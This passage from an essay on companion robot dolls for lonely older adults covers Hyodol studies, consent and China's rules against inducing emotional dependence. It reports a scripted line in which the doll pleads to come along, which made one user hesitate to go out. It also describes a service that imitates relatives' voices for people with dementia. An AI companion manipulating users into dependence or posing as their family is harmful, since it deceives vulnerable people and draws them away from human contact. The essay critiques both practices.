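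It would be unkind to tell either woman to give the doll back, but the doll cannot form an opinion of Bang, good or bad.

The Sparrows' third premise works best when applied to being needed. Like friendship, being needed is a fact about a person's relationship to others as well as a feeling, and the doll does not need anyone. The pretence does have some real effects, though. The doll reminds Bang about meals and medicine, and a person who gets up to "feed" a doll may eat breakfast herself.

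*AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) shows how strong the attachment can become. It draws on interviews by a Korean researcher, Song, published in 2022, with seven people aged 69 to 80 who lived alone and had used Hyodol for at least five months. One woman sewed the doll an outfit from one of her old dresses so that the two of them matched. Another had it photographed beside her at the studio where she sat for her memorial portrait. She said it was like a son to her, and that she wanted to introduce it in the next world to the son she had lost.

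A 75-year-old man at first found the doll "irritating" and "childish", and an 80-year-old man called it "parrot-like", though both later warmed to it. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (2024) compared people who returned the doll with those who kept it.

One woman interviewed, aged 69, felt uneasy about going out without the doll because it seemed to her that "Hyodol wanted to come along". Jung and Kim present this as her projection, but the company wrote a line in which the doll asks to come along, so she may have believed what she heard. A lonely person who hesitates to go out because of a script has lost something, even if she is fond of the doll. The company could drop the plea and keep the warm welcome. "Welcome back, did you see anyone nice?" would greet her just as well and make going out sound like a good idea.

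### What the Hyodol studies can show

In the largest recent study of the doll, Jung and colleagues followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved parts of South Korea for about six months. Their average age was 81, and 93 percent lived alone. The average score on the 15-point depression scale fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80. The number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. The published odds ratio implies that about 60 people left that group while 19 entered it, so not everyone improved after the doll arrived.

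There was no control group, and several other things could have lowered the scores:

- The first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November, so people answered the first in winter and the second in summer or autumn.
- Everyone also received home care visits and had remote interviews about their mood.
- The team chose participants after the dolls were already in their homes, and only from people who agreed to remote mental healthcare.

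Depression did not clearly change among the 14 people clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms. Their score fell by about a point on one questionnaire and rose by nearly two on another. The group is too small to prove that the doll doesn't help people like them, but the study gives no reason to rely on it for that purpose.

There is little controlled evidence. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which the 30 with an AI care robot improved more than the other 30 on isolation, loneliness and depression. It also describes an analysis of Hyodol data in which some groups of users had lower scores afterwards, but the decreases could be due to chance.

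Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether talking more to the doll is a good sign. In Jung and colleagues' data, the 21 people who started chats most often improved by 4.7 points on the depression scale, the 127 in the middle by 2.2, and the 22 who chatted least by 1.0. The doll may have cheered up the talkative people, or people who were recovering may have felt more like talking.

Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, recorded the conversations 12 frequent users had with a robot doll over eight months. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men and four were people with disabilities. Some older and disabled users who talked to the doll a moderate amount became slightly less lonely. Several of the middle-aged men, who talked to it most, stayed as lonely as before or became lonelier. One of them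 averaged nearly 20 exchanges a day. The researchers suspect that bonding more closely with the doll made the men more aware of what their lives lacked. This explanation is a guess, since each group had only four people, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

The conversations show what older people want from the doll. Of 2,057 remarks by the four older adults, 29 percent expressed an emotion and only five asked for general information. One phrase typical of the group was "I feel lonely without you".

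### China's rules on dependence

China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid providers to induce emotional dependence in users. They also contain a duty concerning emergency contacts, and Article 15 deals with older users. In the draft that the government published for comment in December 2025, the emergency-contact duty required providers to encourage older users to name a contact, and to alert that person if the user's life, health or property seemed to be in danger.

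Hyodol already has an alert that the user controls. One woman in Song's interviews became violently sick one night after eating old food. She pressed the doll's hand, as a welfare worker had taught her, and her daughter rushed over. When the provider sends the alert instead, software has to judge when someone is in danger. As with tears in a nursing home, the software may be wrong, or it may be right about something the user wanted to keep private.

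The ban on inducing dependence will be hard to enforce because dependence is hard to tell from fondness. Hours of use are a poor measure, as the two Hyodol studies show. An inspector would do better to read the scripts. A line in which the robot begs the user not to leave is evidence of inducement even if no user becomes dependent, and a company can delete it quickly. When a language model composes the replies, there is no script, so an inspector would have to test how the system responds when a user says goodbye or mentions a plan to see friends.

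The 2025 draft also forbade providers to simulate an older user's relatives. Any company that wanted to sell a doll like Hyodol in China would need to find out whether the adopted text keeps that ban and, if so, what counts as a relative. Some cases are more troubling than others. One Hyodol user's daughter recorded a message for the doll to play in cold weather, telling her mother to stay indoors. The advice really was her daughter's, and the mother said the doll looked adorable to her from then on. A Korean service called A.I.ways Call goes much further. According to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, it mimics the voices of family members to support people with dementia and relieve their carers. The person hears words in her daughter's voice that her daughter may never have said. If she believes her daughter is on the line, this is deception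 even by Sorell and Draper's narrow definition.

Hyodol's own character is between the two. It speaks as a grandchild, but not as any particular one, and few users with clear minds could mistake it for a real grandson. A blanket ban would cover both Hyodol and the voice imitation, though the case against Hyodol is much weaker. Families exhausted by a mother who phones thirty times a day might also welcome the imitation, for reasons that have little to do with deception. Forbidding the service without giving them any other help would leave them just as exhausted.

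### Telling, asking again and planning for the end

Care homes and families don't have to wait for legislators. They can start by telling people what the robot is. Only seven of the 26 studies in Wang and colleagues' review describe how the robot was introduced. In four of those, staff said clearly that it was a robot, and in one they treated it as a human baby. None of the 26 reported a debriefing at the end.

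Telling people once that a robot is a machine is not enough, and staff can undo the explanation within minutes. In a hospital study, a staff member told a patient called Max that PARO had sensors in its whiskers. Staff also told him that PARO seemed to like him and was looking right at him. After some doubt, he later decided that it did like him.

Wang and colleagues recommend telling the person in simple terms what the robot does and checking how clear her mind is that day. If she then talks to the robot as if it were alive, staff can go along with her without adding to the belief. For example, if she says the robot seal is cold, a carer can hand her a blanket but shouldn't volunteer that the seal has missed her. Anyone who thinks silence about a false belief is deceptive will still object. But correcting her every time could be cruel, since she might have to learn again and again that her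 pet is not real.

Families need to be told too, because they decide how often to visit. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, had seen it ease depression considerably, but feared that relatives would visit less often if they felt that a device was looking after their parents. Whoever supplies the doll could tell families plainly that it does not replace visits, and ask them to agree on who will come and when. Such an agreement depends on the family's intentions, and some users have no family.

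Consent raises similar problems. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, includes advance directives and the older person's right to decide among the matters to address before introducing a robot. An advance directive lets someone say, while her mind is clear, whether she would want a robotic pet later on. Following it respects her earlier wishes, but these can conflict with what she comes to want. A woman who once wrote that she wanted no toys may, five years later, reach for a robotic seal every time she sees it. It seems harsh to refuse her the seal because of the directive, though her earlier wishes are a good reason not to offer it unasked.

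Renewing consent can be simple. In one small study, staff greeted each participant, explained that CuDDler was a robotic bear, and asked whether the person would like to get to know it. This takes ten seconds, is honest about what CuDDler is, and lets the person refuse, so a care home could do it at every session. If someone can't answer in words, turning away or pushing the robot aside has to count as a refusal. Asking helps less when people have no alternative, and Deusdad points out that only those with money will be able to choose between a machine and a human carer.

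The end of the arrangement gets the least thought. People can lose their dolls because the doll breaks, the battery fails, a study finishes or a council cancels its contract. One woman Song interviewed felt "empty and fearful" when she had to send Hyodol away for repair, partly because she was afraid of facing an emergency alone. Lee and colleagues collected the dolls from their participants after eight months, including from people who had come to speak of them as family.

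Before handing over a doll, a supplier could plan to lend a plain alarm button during repairs, which would at least ease the fear about emergencies, and to give a date for the doll's return. At the end of a study, researchers could let people keep the robot, or visit more often in the weeks after taking it back. Deusdad notes that no one has done follow-up studies of the ethical consequences after such projects end, so little is known about how people fare.

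A dementia unit could also keep a second, identical robot and swap the two for cleaning. This would probably have spared the person who screamed for the dog. But it deceives residents to protect them from the effects of an earlier false belief, and someone who has tied a ribbon on her robot cat may notice that the ribbon is gone. Staff could instead clean the robot in front of her or let her help brush it, as long as the sight of a battery compartment doesn't frighten her.
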